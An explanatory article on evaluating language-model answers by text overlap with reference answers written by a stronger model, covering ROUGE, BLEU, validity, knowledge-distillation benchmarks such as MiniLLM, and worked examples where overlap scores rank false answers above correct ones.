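# Scoring free-text answers against a stronger model's answers: what text overlap does and does not show about task understanding

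## The problem of grading free text without human answers

A language model is a program that takes a written prompt and produces text in reply, such as a summary, a translation, a letter or an answer to a question. To find out how good a model is, researchers run it on a fixed set of prompts and grade the replies. Grading is easy when a prompt has one right answer that a computer can look for, but much of what people ask has no single right answer. The usual automatic method for grading these replies dates from work on machine translation and summarisation in the early 2000s. It scores each reply by its similarity to a text that a person wrote for the same prompt. Where no such text exists, researchers often have a stronger model write one and score the reply against that instead.

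The *candidate model* is the model under test. A *reference answer*, or reference, is the text that researchers compare its answer to. A *proxy reference* is a reference that a model wrote, used in place of one that a person wrote or checked. The *reference model* is the stronger model that wrote it. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-references" for proxy references, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses "hypothesis" for the candidate's output.

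### One prompt, many right answers

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the problem using sets. Let $Q$ be a question and $A_Q$ the set of all texts that answer it correctly. Grading a response $R$ means deciding whether $R$ belongs to $A_Q$. If the set has only one member, a program can do this by comparing two strings. But most questions of interest have too many correct answers to list, because the same point can be worded in many ways.

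The members of the set don't have to look alike, either. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) mentions acronyms as a simple case. "WHO" and "World Health Organization" name the same body but share no words. Ito and colleagues point out that a small change in wording can also matter a great deal, since adding a single negation can turn a good text into a bad one.

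Some tasks are even more open-ended and may not fit the set notation's assumption that a response is either correct or not. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) examines title writing, among other tasks, and there are more good titles than any list could include. The data behind *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) includes the prompt "Write me a poem about frogs", and it is doubtful that any clear line separates correct from incorrect answers to it.

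Multiple choice avoids this problem by accepting only one of the listed options as correct, so a program can mark the test. But the model is shown the right answer and only has to distinguish it from the wrong ones, so its score does not quite measure the ability to write the answer unaided. One option may also stand out from the others, and a model can pick it for that reason without using the question.

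Programs can also check some tasks that have many right answers. In mathematics, a symbolic checker can confirm that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number. Chandak and colleagues also consider a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and links) containing a cycle. Infinitely many graphs satisfy the request, and a short program can verify any of them, whereas comparing an answer with one reference graph would be harder. Ordinary prose is more difficult to grade because it also allows many right answers, but no short program can verify them.

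### The procedure and its three parts

What researchers do, then, is swap the question "is this response in the set of correct answers?" for an easier one, "is this response like a known member of the set?" For that they need a set of prompts, a reference for each prompt, and a rule that turns a pair of texts into a number. With $n$ prompts the candidate's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(R_i, a_i)$$

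where $R_i$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $i$, $a_i$ is the reference for that prompt, and sim is the rule. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, state the assumption that holds this up: the more similar an output is to the reference, the better it is. That is plausible at the very top of the scale, since a text identical to a correct reference is correct. It gets weaker with each step down, because a text can move away from the reference by changing its wording or by changing its content, and the number may not distinguish the two.

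The rule can count shared words and word sequences, as ROUGE and BLEU do, or compare lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning. It can also be a *judge model*, a language model that researchers prompt to grade an answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes judge models as a standard choice for open-ended tasks because they are cheap and scale well. Including a reference answer in the prompt makes a large difference, because the judge can then compare two texts instead of having to work out whether the answer is right without one.

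Mu and colleagues give a clear early example of this procedure. They trained models to work from compressed instructions. To see how much the compression hurt performance, they used ROUGE-L to compare the models' outputs with completions from OpenAI's text-davinci models. Only one part of their test data, a set of 252 prompts, had human-written answers.

### Why a commercial model writes the references

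Chandak and colleagues observe that human experts are too slow and too expensive to keep up with the demand for evaluation. Kanojia and colleagues say much the same of human translators, whose total cost grows with every language pair. The 2026 round of WMT, a recurring machine translation competition, included ten language pairs with no human reference. In specialised fields, qualified people are also scarce. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) notes that crowdworkers, the cheap and plentiful source of human labels, may not be able to label specialised material satisfactorily.

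Some prompts have no human-written answer. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter any prompt they like, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. The published data contain the prompts, replies and votes, but no correct answers, so for *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had to collect references from a range of models before they could compute overlap. They also say that good references for complex open-ended tasks can cost even more than votes. That seems right, because choosing the better of two essays takes less work than writing another one.

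A proxy reference is no better than the model that wrote it, so researchers use the strongest model they can get, usually a proprietary one that they pay for by the query. It can answer thousands of prompts in whatever field or language they need. But nobody checks these answers, for the same reasons that researchers do without human references. A team that cannot find a plant pathologist to write two hundred answers will probably not find one to check two hundred model answers either.

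### Three questions in one number

Using a score against proxy references to measure task understanding assumes that the reference is right, that the scoring rule detects agreement in meaning, and that agreement with a right answer shows the candidate understood the task. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the prompt contains the note "The clinic is open from 9 to 5 on weekdays and from 10 to 1 on Saturdays" and asks for the Saturday hours in one sentence.

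- **The reference is wrong.** The reference model slips and writes that the clinic is open from 9 to 5 on Saturdays. The candidate writes that it is open from 10 to 1. The rule registers, quite properly, that the two texts disagree, and the candidate did read the note: ask it for the weekday hours and it gives 9 to 5. It loses the mark all the same.
- **The rule misreads.** The reference is now correct: "The clinic is open from 10 to 1 on Saturdays." A candidate that has read the note just as well writes "Saturday hours: ten in the morning until one in the afternoon." The only word the two texts share is "the", so a rule that counts shared words gives almost nothing. The same rule would give a high score to "The clinic is open from 9 to 1 on Saturdays", which is false and differs from the reference in a single word.
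- **The match shows nothing about the task.** Reference and candidate both have 10 to 1, and the rule detects the match. But this candidate repeats the last pair of times in any note it receives. Ask it for the weekday hours and it still answers 10 to 1.

The score alone does not show which of these faults has occurred, and each needs a different remedy. If a reference is wrong, someone has to read the references to find out. If the scoring rule misreads answers, it has to be replaced. The third fault stays hidden until someone alters the prompts. Even careful authors conflate these faults. *Agri-MRAG* (2026), on a system that answers questions about agricultural images, warns that its overlap scores mainly measure consistency with the reference wording, not whether the diagnosis is correct. The warning is sound, but it does not separate two reasons a wrong diagnosis can score high. The rule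 may reward familiar wording, or the reference itself may name the wrong disease.

### Task understanding in a testable sense

"Grasped the task" needs a definition that an experiment can test. For these scores, a candidate has *task understanding* when its answer is right because of what the instruction and the input say, and changes correctly when they change. The clinic candidate that always repeats the last pair of times fails the second condition, which shows that even its correct answers don't meet the first.

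*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), by Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, develops this idea. A contrast set is a small group of test items that experts make by editing one original item slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. One of their items concerns an astronaut whose career followed a normal path "once she was picked". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events, though nearly every word stays the same. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. Gardner and colleagues note that such tests can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that the model has it, because nobody can write out every possible edit. The same limit applies to tests of task understanding as defined here.

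Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, review several philosophical accounts of understanding. One defines it as grasping what would happen if things were different, and another as a kind of control that survives changes of detail. The testable definition borrows from both. Queloz and Beckmann ask for more than this definition does. They argue that a model can succeed on a benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts, so a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis needs to know something about the mechanisms inside the model that produced it. That may well be true for the doctor, but someone who scores free text seldom has such evidence, and a behavioural definition at least gives a test that a model can fail.

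A good explanation of a task does not prove the ability to do it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the two separately, first checking whether a model defines a concept correctly and then counting how often it makes mistakes when using the concept, for example to classify cases. Prompts that asked only for definitions would not reveal the difference, however good the reference answers were.

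### Validity, and two kinds of agreement

*Validity* is whether a score measures what people say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the question arises because a capability, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, and scores can only be indicators of it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide the path from capability to conclusion into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the known answer, and the claim is whatever the researchers then say about the model's reasoning.

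A study with proxy references has the same structure. The phenomenon might be the ability to follow instructions, and the task might be to answer a thousand prompts. The metric would then be word overlap with a stronger model's answers, and the claim would be that one candidate follows instructions better than another. The first two of the three questions concern the metric. The third is whether the task measures the phenomenon, which would remain open even with perfect references and a perfect scoring rule.

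Validity also depends on the claim, since a score may be good enough for one and useless for another. The distinction that matters most is between ranking whole systems and grading single answers. Suppose people and a metric have both scored the answers of several candidates to $n$ prompts. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out two ways to measure how well they agree:

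$$r_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the lists of the candidates' human scores and metric scores on prompt $i$, $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the corresponding lists of averages over all prompts, and $C$ is a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. Answer-level agreement computes a correlation for each prompt and then averages the correlations. System-level agreement averages each candidate's scores over all prompts and then computes a single correlation.

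A metric can agree with human graders about which system is better and still disagree with them about most individual answers. In a constructed example with four prompts, the graders give candidate A a 1 and candidate B a 0 every time. The metric gives A 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and gives B 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A's average is 0.45 and B's is 0.35, so the metric ranks the systems correctly and system-level agreement is +1. But on three of the four prompts the metric scores B's answer higher, so answer-level agreement is −0.5. Real cases are usually milder. Over many prompts, errors that affect all candidates alike tend to cancel, so a real difference between systems shows up in the averages, but errors that favour one candidate do not cancel.

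*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) therefore warns against inferring one kind of agreement from the other, and adds that researchers mostly need system-level agreement because they use scores to choose between systems. Some uses, however, require reliable scores for individual answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports that some earlier work counted an answer as correct whenever its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. System-level agreement can also make a metric look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, points out that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. Adding a few poor systems to the comparison raises the correlation, even though the metric may be no better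 at telling the best two apart.

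## How a stronger model's answers become the answer key

### Pseudo references in translation and summarisation

The practice of scoring machine text against other machine text predates modern chatbots. In 2007 Joshua Albrecht and Rebecca Hwa proposed evaluating machine translations against the output of other translation systems when no human translation was available. They called these outputs pseudo references and did not assume they were correct. Their metric measured how closely a translation resembled each pseudo reference, then weighted each resemblance using a regression model fitted to human ratings. The scores agreed with human judgement about as well as standard metrics that relied on human translations did. In 2008 they reported that the method also worked on data from other years and other source languages.

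Annie Louis and Ani Nenkova worked on the same problem for summaries in papers from 2009 to 2013. They compared a summary with the document it summarised, which needs no reference. They also compared it with the pool of all other systems' summaries of that document, assuming that content many systems select is probably important. The comparison with the pool ranked systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, but this system-level agreement is little evidence of how well the method scores any single summary.

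Both projects had some protection against a bad reference. Albrecht and Hwa used human ratings to judge how far to trust each system, and Louis and Nenkova used many systems, so one system's mistake had little effect. The current procedure usually has neither safeguard, so nothing in the calculation can reveal a mistake by the reference model.

### From prompt to score

Many of the examples come from research on *knowledge distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Researchers train dozens of students and need a quick way to compare them. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an evaluation that later distillation papers copied. It uses five sets of prompts, ranging in size from 80 to about 10,000.

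The number of prompts affects how much the score varies by chance. *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the same five sets and ran each student with five random seeds, which fix the random choices a model makes while generating text. The standard deviation of ROUGE-L across seeds was between 0.15 and 0.61 points on the 80-prompt set, depending on the student, and between 0.04 and 0.21 on one of the large sets. The kind of prompt matters too. Gu and colleagues sorted one set by reference length and found that their method had little advantage where the reference was five tokens (words or pieces of words) or shorter. In their main comparison, the two largest sets include only prompts with references of at least eleven tokens. That choice is reasonable and they state it, but a reader who missed it would expect the advantage to hold for short references too. A paper should therefore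 publish its prompts and any rule used to select them.

"ChatGPT" doesn't sufficiently identify a reference model, since OpenAI has changed the model behind that name many times. Mu and colleagues, in their work on compressed instructions, specify that text-davinci-001 wrote the references for one part of their data and text-davinci-003 wrote those for the other. OpenAI withdrew both models in January 2024, so nobody can generate those answers again, even though the versions are known.

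It also matters whether the candidate was trained on the reference model's output. Mu and colleagues trained their candidates on text from the same two davinci models that wrote most of the references. Their LLaMA-7B candidate, given the full instruction, had a ROUGE-L of 48.1 on new instructions with davinci references and 27.0 on the 252 prompts with human-written references. Some of that gap must come from the prompts, because the human-written prompts are longer and less like the training data. Still, a control model that was never given the instruction scored 31.4 against the davinci references, more than the fully instructed model scored against the human references. A ROUGE-L score therefore means very little unless the reader knows who wrote the references and what the candidate was trained on.

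The wording of the request to the reference model sets the length and style of the key. For the clinic note, which gives Saturday hours of 10 to 1, a reference model told to be brief may write "10 to 1", while one without that instruction may write a friendly paragraph that also covers the weekday hours and suggests phoning ahead. Both are correct. But a ten-word answer can cover at most a sixth of a sixty-word reference, so a short answer scores well against the brief reference and badly against the paragraph. Researchers may not control all the instructions the reference model receives. Mu and colleagues reproduce a hidden prompt that a Reddit user got ChatGPT to reveal, which told the model to answer as concisely as possible and to keep lists short. That prompt also affected any references collected through the website at that time. A paper should print its prompt in full and say whether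 it used the website or the programming interface, where the researcher normally writes the standing instructions.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the *temperature* controls how it picks among them. Near zero it nearly always takes the likeliest word; at 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 1, then, the reference is one draw out of many, and a second draw might be worded quite differently. Researchers can sample several references to reduce this element of luck. One common rule scores the candidate's answer $R_i$ against whichever of the $m$ references it matches best:

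$$s_i = \max_{1 \le j \le m} \text{sim}(R_i, a_{ij})$$

Adding a reference can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a score with five references is not comparable with a score with one. The paper therefore has to report $m$ as well as the temperature.

Some of the sampled texts will be unusable, because the reference model may refuse, stop mid-sentence at its length limit, or return an error message. If a refusal stays in the key, a candidate that also refuses gets a high score and one that answers properly gets almost none. Deleting the prompt fixes this but changes the test, because only prompts with usable reference answers remain, so it is worth reporting how many prompts were deleted and why.

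The reference texts should then stay fixed. Publishing them matters more than publishing the method used to generate them, because a hosted model can change or disappear. The candidmates' settings need the same care. Gu and colleagues sampled every candidate at temperature 1, with a limit of 512 tokens and five seeds, which they list. Their footnote on the references written by ChatGPT gives no such details.

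### Who wrote the answers in the common test sets

The five sets have quite different origins, but the main text calls all the references "ground truth", and that footnote is easy to miss. The table also includes Mu and colleagues' data.

| Test set | Prompts | Who wrote the references |
|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 500 | Employees of the software company Databricks |
| SelfInst | 252 | Human experts |
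| Super-Natural Instructions (S-NI) | about 9,000, before selection by length | Mostly the human annotators of existing datasets |
| Unnatural Instructions (UnNI) | 10,000, before selection by length | A GPT-3 model |
| VicunaEval | 80 | ChatGPT |
| Alpaca+, seen and unseen instructions | 1,000 each | text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 |

"Self-Instruct" refers both to a small set of expert-written tasks and to a much larger set of training data that a model generated. Mu and colleagues used the small set as their human test and the large one for training and for their machine-written test items. Ko and colleagues describe Unnatural Instructions as evidence that AI-made data can be as good as human-made data for training. That may be true, but training can tolerate a fair number of wrong examples if most are right, whereas a wrong answer in an answer key misgrades every model that gets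 the item right. Mu and colleagues call their training collection noisy and imperfect, and they took two of their three test splits from it.

### MiniLLM and the 80 ChatGPT answers

Gu and colleagues wanted a better way to train students. The usual method pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which a small model cannot manage. They minimised instead the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

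$$\text{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to a text $y$ and $q(y)$ is the probability that the student gives to it. The average runs over texts that the student produces, so the student pays for writing things the teacher finds unlikely but pays little for leaving out some of the teacher's rarer phrasings. It ends up concentrating on what the teacher would most typically write.

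They compared students and teachers in two ways, with ROUGE-L against the references and with grades from GPT-4. The table shows the results for the OPT models on the set with ChatGPT's references and on DollyEval, where people wrote the references. All the students shown learned by the new method.

| OPT model | VicunaEval, ROUGE-L | VicunaEval, GPT-4 | DollyEval, ROUGE-L | DollyEval, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
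| 1.3B student | 17.9 | 50.6 | 26.7 | 60.7 |
| 2.7B student | 19.1 | 55.9 | 27.4 | 63.2 |
| 6.7B student | 18.7 | 60.1 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| 13B teacher | 17.8 | 58.0 | 29.2 | 70.3 |

("B" stands for billions of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.) On DollyEval, the ROUGE-L and GPT-4 rankings differ only in whether the largest student or the teacher comes first, and the margin is small in both. On VicunaEval, ROUGE-L ranks the 2.7B student first and the teacher last, tied with a student a tenth of its size, whereas GPT-4 ranks the 6.7B student first, the teacher second and the 2.7B student third. The disagreement is more extreme in the GPT-2 family, where a student of 120 million parameters has a higher ROUGE-L on VicunaEval than its teacher of 1.5 billion (16.9 against 16.3) but a much lower GPT-4 grade (34.1 against 48.6).

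The spread across seeds that Ko and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how much of this is chance, although their students were GPT-2 models. With their largest standard deviation, 0.61, an average over five seeds would have a standard error of about 0.27, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.39. The 2.7B student's lead over the 6.7B student is 0.4, which may well be chance. Its lead over the teacher is 1.3, more than three times the standard error, which is hard to explain by seed variation alone. A different set of 80 prompts might give different results.

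Gu and colleagues noticed that students sometimes beat their teachers on ROUGE-L. They suggest this is because the teacher learned by continuing human-written text and may go wrong when continuing its own, whereas the students practised on their own output. But if that were the whole explanation, one would expect GPT-4 to prefer the 2.7B student to the teacher as well. The training objective may also contribute. At temperature 1, the teacher's answers include many of its less usual phrasings, while the student has mostly kept the typical ones, which are more likely to match what ChatGPT wrote. Scoring the teacher again at a lower temperature would be an easy way to test this.

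Machine-written references may not be the only reason students outscore the teacher on ROUGE-L. On S-NI, where people wrote most of the references, the 2.7B and 6.7B students also score higher than the teacher (30.7 and 32.5 against 30.4). That set has no GPT-4 grades, so it is unknown whether the students really were better there.

Nor does the GPT-4 column show which VicunaEval ranking is right. GPT-4 saw the candidate's answer and the reference side by side, labelled as the work of two AI assistants, and gave each a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The published figure is a ratio:

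$$\text{GPT-4 score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i g(R_i)}{\sum_i g(a_i)}$$

where $g$ is GPT-4's mark. A score of 60.1 means that the student's answers earned about 60% of the marks that ChatGPT's answers earned. So ChatGPT's text enters both columns, once as the wording to match and once as the yardstick for the marks, and a model does the marking. Gu and colleagues did ask people to compare models, but on 50 prompts from SelfInst and with students from the LLaMA family. For the OPT models on VicunaEval no human judgement exists, and the disagreement between the two columns remains open.

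### The same test sets in 2026

The evaluation that Gu and colleagues built has stayed in use longer than the models they built it for. Ko and colleagues reused its test sets and both of its measures in 2024. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) kept the five test sets but replaced ROUGE-L with scores from a large Llama model. *DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, February 2026) used all five sets with ROUGE-L and, based on earlier work, describes that measure as suitable for instruction-following tests.

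Dhakal and colleagues do not say who wrote the VicunaEval references, but their ROUGE-L figures for the 1.5B GPT-2 teacher match those of Gu and colleagues to the decimal on all five sets, so the references are very probably still the ChatGPT answers. ROUGE-L and model grades also still disagree. On VicunaEval, their 1.1B student has a higher ROUGE-L than its Llama teacher (18.2 against 17.5) but a lower grade from GPT-4o-mini (20.8 against 26.1).

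Who wrote the references also affects one of the paper's headline results, that a GPT-2 student with 340 million parameters slightly surpasses its teacher. Over all five sets, the student's average ROUGE-L is 23.72 and the teacher's is 23.52. On DollyEval, SelfInst and S-NI alone, where the references come mostly from people, the student averages 23.03 and the teacher 23.17. The student's lead comes from VicunaEval and Unnatural Instructions, the two sets with machine-written references. The margins are tiny either way, but a paper that averages over such sets should at least report the two kinds separately.

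### How researchers have checked the references

Few of these papers report any check of the machine-written answers, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) did check theirs in *The Critique of Critique*. They wanted to grade critiques, meaning written feedback on a model's answer, but had no human-written material to compare them with, so they had GPT-4 write a reference answer and a reference critique for each question. Earlier work had also used GPT-4 this way, such as MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with some GPT-4 reference answers. Two postgraduate students, who could search online, then rated the results from 1 to 7. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56.

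Those high marks made a fair case, in 2024, for using GPT-4 in this way. But an average doesn't show how the errors were distributed. An average of 6.51 could mean that about 8% of the answers were useless and scored 1 while the rest scored 7, or that about half the answers had one small flaw each. The difference matters a lot for an answer key, and a count of wrong answers would have shown which was true. The questions were also fairly easy to check, since they covered question answering, reasoning, entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and summarisation. Sun and colleagues left out tasks such as code generation, where finding errors requires special tools, and they concede that their measure of coverage does not suit creative tasks with many good answers.

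The human benchmark also depended on GPT-4. A critique's recall was the share of points in the reference critique that it also made. For the human scores, people rather than GPT-4 decided whether each point was present, but the list of points still came from GPT-4's critique. If GPT-4 had overlooked a flaw, a critique that caught it gained no recall under either method. The automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. These correlations show that GPT-4 applied the list much as people did, but they can't show that the list was complete, because both methods used the same one.

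## How ROUGE and BLEU turn shared words into a score

Most of the scores in the distillation papers come from ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. Both metrics score the candidate's answer by comparing it only with the reference, without using the prompt.

### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. "The drug is safe" contains four 1-grams (the single words) and three 2-grams: "the drug", "drug is" and "is safe". ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the candidate's answer $R$ shares with the reference $a$:

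$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_R(g),\ \text{count}_a(g)\big)$$

Here $g$ runs over all n-grams of length $n$, $\text{count}_R(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the answer, and $\text{count}_a(g)$ is the number of times it occurs in the reference. *Precision* is $M_n$ divided by the number of n-grams in the answer, which gives the share of the answer that also occurs in the reference. *Recall* is $M_n$ divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, which gives the share of the reference that the answer covers.

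The R in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented". Recall alone was a reasonable choice for summarisation contests with a length limit, because no system could win by including everything. A chatbot's answer usually has no such limit, and most papers now report F1, an average of precision and recall that is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

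ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS) instead of n-grams. This is the longest list of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If $|R|$ and $|a|$ are the lengths of the answer and the reference in words, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|R|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|a|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{|R| + |a|}$$

All these scores run from 0 to 1. Papers often multiply them by 100, so a ROUGE-L of 17.9 in the MiniLLM results means 0.179.

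### BLEU

In the 2002 paper *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a cheap substitute for human judges so that developers of translation systems could check the effect of each day's changes. BLEU leaves out recall, the share of the reference words that a translation contains, because Papineni and colleagues expected to have several human translations of every sentence. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the translation "I always invariably perpetually do" has higher recall than "I always do" but is plainly worse.

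Precision without recall is easy to exploit. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", a translation consisting of the word "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7, since every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts: an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, which brings the precision down to 2/7. (Taking the minimum in the ROUGE formula has the same effect.) The two-word translation "of the" also gets perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase, so BLEU multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

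$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4} \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$, $c$ is the number of words in the candidate's output and $r$ is the number of words in the reference. An output half as long as the reference keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its score. BLEU has no separate penalty for long outputs because surplus words already lower the precision.

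Papineni and colleagues add up the counts over a whole test set before they compute $p_n$, $c$ and $r$. This matters because BLEU multiplies the four precisions together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Zeros are very rare over hundreds of sentences but common in single answers. A three-word answer, for example, has no 4-grams. People who score answers one by one therefore add a small correction called *smoothing*, as Chang and colleagues did, and different corrections give different scores. Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for single answers. They write that it needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and they give the example of a system that loses most of its longer matches because it writes "East Asian economy", a perfectly good phrase, where every reference has "economy of East Asia".

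### A worked example

The answer "The drug is not safe for pregnant women" contradicts the reference "The drug is safe for pregnant women", but it contains all seven reference words in the same order, so the longest common subsequence (LCS) is 7. Precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7, and F1 is 14/15, or about 0.93. The correct paraphrase "Expectant mothers can take it without risk" shares no words with the reference, so its LCS and F1 are both 0.

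BLEU is lower for the negated answer because "not" interrupts the longer n-grams. The answer matches the reference on 7 of its 8 single words, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 runs of four. It is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1, and

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^{1/4} = 0.50$$

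The table adds two more answers to the same reference.

| Answer | Agrees with the reference? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for pregnant women | No | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| No drug is safe for pregnant women | No | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| It is safe for pregnant women | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Expectant mothers can take it without risk | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

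Both false answers score higher than both correct ones on all three ROUGE measures. BLEU ranks the correct answer "It is safe for pregnant women" above the false answer with "not" in the middle. But the other false answer, "No drug is safe for pregnant women", gets the highest BLEU score in the table because its negation comes at the start and leaves six consecutive words unchanged. BLEU scores here depend on where the changed word is, which has little to do with how much the change matters.

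Word order causes a similar problem for ROUGE-L. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as an example of sentences with the same meaning. Their longest shared subsequence is "France's capital", so they score 0.5 against each other. The incorrect answer "France's capital is Rome" scores 0.75 against the first sentence.

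### Labels that share words

Overlap scores are often reliable for short, fixed answers, but Doostmohammadi and colleagues found an exception in a task where the model has to say how two sentences, A and B, are related. The allowed labels are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". If the reference is "B entails A" and the candidate answers "B contradicts A", the two share "B" and "A" in that order, so the LCS is 2. Both texts have three words, so the F1 is 2/3. Every wrong label in this task gets the same score. "Plausible" also scores 2/3 when the reference is "Not Plausible", because precision is 1 and recall is 1/2.

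For a candidate that always gives one of the three labels and is right on a share $q$ of the items, the average score is

$$\frac{2}{3}(1 - q) + q = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{q}{3}$$

A candidate that is always wrong scores 0.67, and one that picks labels at random scores about 0.78. Among candidates that keep to the labels, a higher $q$ still gives a higher score, so the ranking is right even though the scores are misleadingly high. But a candidate that correctly reports a contradiction by writing "They contradict each other" shares no word with "B contradicts A" and scores 0, lower than a candidate that gives the wrong label every time. Doostmohammadi and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind also distort averages over many tasks, because they raise the overall score of a model that cannot do them.

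### Length and repetition

The LCS can't be longer than the shorter of the two texts. If the longer text has $k$ times as many words as the shorter one, then

$$F_1 \le \frac{2}{1 + k}$$

whatever the texts say. With texts of equal length the ceiling is 1, with one twice as long it is 0.67, and with one five times as long it is 0.33. The ceiling is the same whether the answer or the reference is the long one.

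This matters for proxy references because models differ a lot in how much they write. In Chang and colleagues' data, references from Gemini-2.5-Pro were on average about 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and references from Claude-3.7-Sonnet about 1.6 times as long. Those ratios limit ROUGE-L to at most 0.36 and 0.77, respectively. A candidate's ROUGE-L could therefore double when researchers change the reference model, even if its answers stay the same and both sets of references are correct.

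Repeating a correct answer lowers its F1. If an answer consists of the reference written out $k$ times, the LCS is still the length of the reference, so recall stays at 1, precision falls to $1/k$, and F1 falls to $2/(1+k)$, which is 0.67 for two copies. But repetition can raise recall when the answer's words are in a different order from the reference. If the reference is "on Saturdays from ten to one" and the answer is "from ten to one on Saturdays", the LCS is 4 of 6 words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Writing the answer twice puts all six reference words in the right order, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 0.5, so F1 stays at 0.67. The repetition would therefore look like an improvement in a paper that reports recall without F1. In BLEU, clipping prevents repeated words from earning extra credit, and the additional copies lower precision.

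### Combining several references

The maximum rule from the last section, which keeps the answer's best score against any one reference, is the default in TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, one of the software packages for computing the metric. The alternative is to average over the $m$ references:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(R_i, a_{ij})$$

The maximum and average rules can give very different scores. Suppose the references are "The drug is safe for pregnant women" and "Expectant mothers can take it without risk". An answer identical to either one scores 1 under the maximum rule but 0.5 under the average, because it shares no words with the other. Averaging therefore lowers scores when the references are varied, even though people collect several references to get that variety. The maximum rule avoids this problem but is more vulnerable to errors in the references. If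 one of five references is wrong, an answer that copies it word for word still gets full marks.

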